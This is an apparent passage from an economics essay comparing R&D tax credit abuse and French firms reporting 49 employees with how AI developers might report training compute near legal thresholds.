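HMRC attributes the improvement to a large increase in compliance staff since 2021–22 and to rules it introduced in 2023, which require companies to claim online and describe their projects. The new rules probably helped, but the biggest fall in the table came in 2022–23, before companies had to follow them. Parliament also made the relief for small companies less generous in April 2023, which would have reduced the reward for a bad claim. HMRC's figures don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

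The recent figures are also uncertain. For 2023–24, HMRC thinks the true loss could be between £297 million and £860 million. The last two rows are projections from older claims, and HMRC will probably not have results from random checks on 2025–26 claims until its 2028–29 accounts. The head of the National Audit Office, which audits the government, again qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts, partly because of errors and fraud in research relief, as he has every year since 2019–20 (NAO, 2026).

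Error and fraud is a wider category than relabelling, since it includes arithmetic mistakes and invented projects. But HMRC's estimate more than tripled once its staff checked claims at random, which is a reason to be wary of low estimates.

### The trade in credit studies

Many companies hire advisers to work out their research credit. The advisers interview staff, sort past projects into qualifying and non-qualifying ones, and write a study to support the claim. Accounting firms have done this since the early years of the credit, as Coopers & Lybrand did for Norwest, and specialist firms such as alliantgroup now compete with them.

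Some advisers take a share of the refund. In *Ridgely v. Lew* (2014), a federal judge ruled that the IRS had no power to ban accountants from charging such fees for ordinary refund claims. Alliantgroup's capped hourly fee in *Betz* partly depended on the refund.

There is a good argument for paying tax advisers a share of the credit. A small company may have no tax specialist and little cash, and most very small firms that do research never claim the credit. An adviser who takes a share bears the risk that the claim will fail, but earns as much from a weak claim that nobody audits as from a sound one. In the George case, the judge accepted less than a quarter of the research expenses in the consultants' study.

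A company that expects a refund from a study of past years may do more research later, but the study can only change how the company describes the work it has already done. Some of these new descriptions are useful, because employees may not have realized that their work qualified. But relabelling is also easiest at this stage, because people choose the descriptions after they know what each one is worth.

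In Britain, HMRC has begun to act against agents who abused research tax relief, according to Challinor (2025) in *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*, a commentary from the accounting firm Cooper Parry. Companies must now name any agent who helped with a claim, so HMRC can see whether many doubtful claims come from the same agent.

### Why do so many French companies have 49 employees?

In France, companies take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council through which they consult employees, with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, as well as a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Mass layoffs also cost them more.

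Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used the tax records of French companies from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. In most countries the number of companies falls smoothly as size increases. France had a bulge just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer companies than expected at larger sizes. About 12 percent of companies with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the following year, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52.

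Garicano and colleagues calculated from the shortage of larger companies that the duties had the same effect as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the total cost at 3.4 percent of national income, allowing for rigid French wages. Their model assumes that companies really did stay small, because it is difficult to hide an employee who has a contract and a pension, and France had about one inspector for every hundred companies with ten or more employees.

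Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) challenged that assumption in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. They pointed out that employers fill in the headcount on tax forms themselves. When the researchers rebuilt the headcount from payroll records, which list every employee and carry heavy fines for mistakes, the spike at 49 disappeared.

Companies were often careless about the tax form. At any size, only 10 to 20 percent of them reported the number of employees that the payroll records implied. But carelessness doesn't explain why the share that reported too few jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the 50-employee threshold. Companies that really had 50 employees or slightly more were especially likely to report exactly 49.

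These companies reported all their employees to the social security system but fewer to the tax office, where the headcount did not affect their tax. The inspectors that Garicano and colleagues mention had little reason to look at the tax form. But the headcount on it was often the only one that employees and unions could find, because commercial websites publish it. The legal headcount, which averages full-time equivalents over months, is hard to calculate and isn't public.

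As a result, the duties depended on the size a company reported. The share of companies with a works council rose from about 25 percent to 60 percent when declared size passed 49, but barely changed when actual size did.

Garicano and colleagues found some evidence of real adjustment, such as a rise in investment per worker just below the threshold. But a company with 52 employees that reported 49 could appear to invest 6 percent more per worker without changing anything. Garicano and colleagues also found a fainter break at 50 in some payroll-based counts. France Stratégie (2025), a French government policy unit, found a slight excess of companies just under 50 full-time employees. Some companies probably avoid hiring the fiftieth person, but much of the spike just below 50 seems to come from underreporting. If so, the estimated cost of the duties is too high, because many companies above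 the threshold weren't complying with them.

### What the French case suggests about AI

The French threshold is a better guide than the research credit to how companies will respond to AI laws. The credit has been the main comparison so far because its technical definition resembles those in AI laws, but it gives money to companies that qualify. California's and New York's laws instead impose duties and possible fines, so a developer just above 10^26 operations would usually prefer to be just below it.

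The French and Chinese studies also suggest that trouble is likely with numbers that are easy to change and hard for outsiders to check. Companies in both studies changed such a number, although one group wanted it higher and the other lower.

| Threshold | Where companies want to be | Number that moved | Number that was harder to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share of sales, China | Above | Research costs within administrative expenses | Sales |
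| 50 employees, France | Below | Headcount on the tax form | Headcount from payroll records |
| Training compute, AI laws (prediction) | Below | Operations that the developer counts as training | Chips used and hours run |

The first prediction is that reported compute totals will cluster below the thresholds more than actual training runs do. It is based on the French case, because training compute, like the French legal headcount, is hard to calculate, usually confidential, and declared by the company that would bear the duties. Little Sandy Coal also supports the prediction, since a choice about what to count moved one project across the 80 percent threshold without any change in the work.

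Companies will probably also argue about who the developer is. In France, the break at 50 employees was less pronounced when Garicano and colleagues counted all the companies in a business group together, possibly because some groups had divided their staff among subsidiaries. California's revenue test guards against this by including the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Compute is harder to assign, because one company may train a model, another may modify it, and a third may own the computers. The EU's one-third rule gives companies that modify models a similar reason to stay below a threshold.

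A third prediction is that companies will keep pushing to raise the thresholds or narrow what counts toward them. Companies ask for wider definitions when they want coverage, as they did when they fought the discovery test and as OpenAI did over rented computers, and for narrower ones when they don't. In France, a 2019 law made some duties, including profit-sharing, apply only after a company has been above the threshold for five consecutive years. That was reasonable for companies that grow briefly and shrink again, but it also lets a growing company postpone its duties for years. A similar delay would make little sense for AI models, which developers often replace within months.

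So far, there is more evidence of the second and third kinds of behavior in AI than of the first. France and Germany have lobbied for a higher EU threshold on behalf of local companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members the laws regulate, favors a narrower count of training compute. The leading developers have kept training larger models, and the number of models trained with more than 10^25 operations has kept rising. We can't tell from that number whether any other developer stopped short of the threshold.

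The French study would be hard to repeat for AI. Garicano and colleagues could see a bulge because they had data on about 200,000 manufacturers in each year. Probably no more than about 30 models exceed 10^26 operations, and most developers don't publish their totals. Two or three models just below the threshold might be there by chance.

### Why AI developers may behave differently

The leading developers compete to have the most capable model, so one that stops training early to stay under a legal threshold gives up much more than a French employer who stops at 49 employees. Complying with the law also costs the largest companies little relative to their revenue. If complying with California's law cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic at its current rate of sales.

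Developers also publicize the size of their data centers and training runs to impress customers and investors. A company that has announced a huge training run can't easily tell an attorney general that it was small. Some developers may welcome being covered by the law, because a place on an official list of the most advanced models is good publicity.

Because there are so few large developers, officials could look closely at each one. Chen and colleagues saw this advantage in a threshold that few companies reach. The gap between one generation of models and the next would also make it harder for a developer to falsely claim to be under the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues note that a company with 70 employees would find it harder to claim 49 than one with 51 would. Similarly, a developer whose training run used six times the threshold would find it hard to claim that it had stayed below.

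These reasons are weaker for smaller companies. A developer training its first large model may have little public record to contradict and may want to avoid the cost of compliance, and its total may be close enough to the threshold that the counting method matters. Publicity is also no check on unannounced models that companies of any size keep for their own use.
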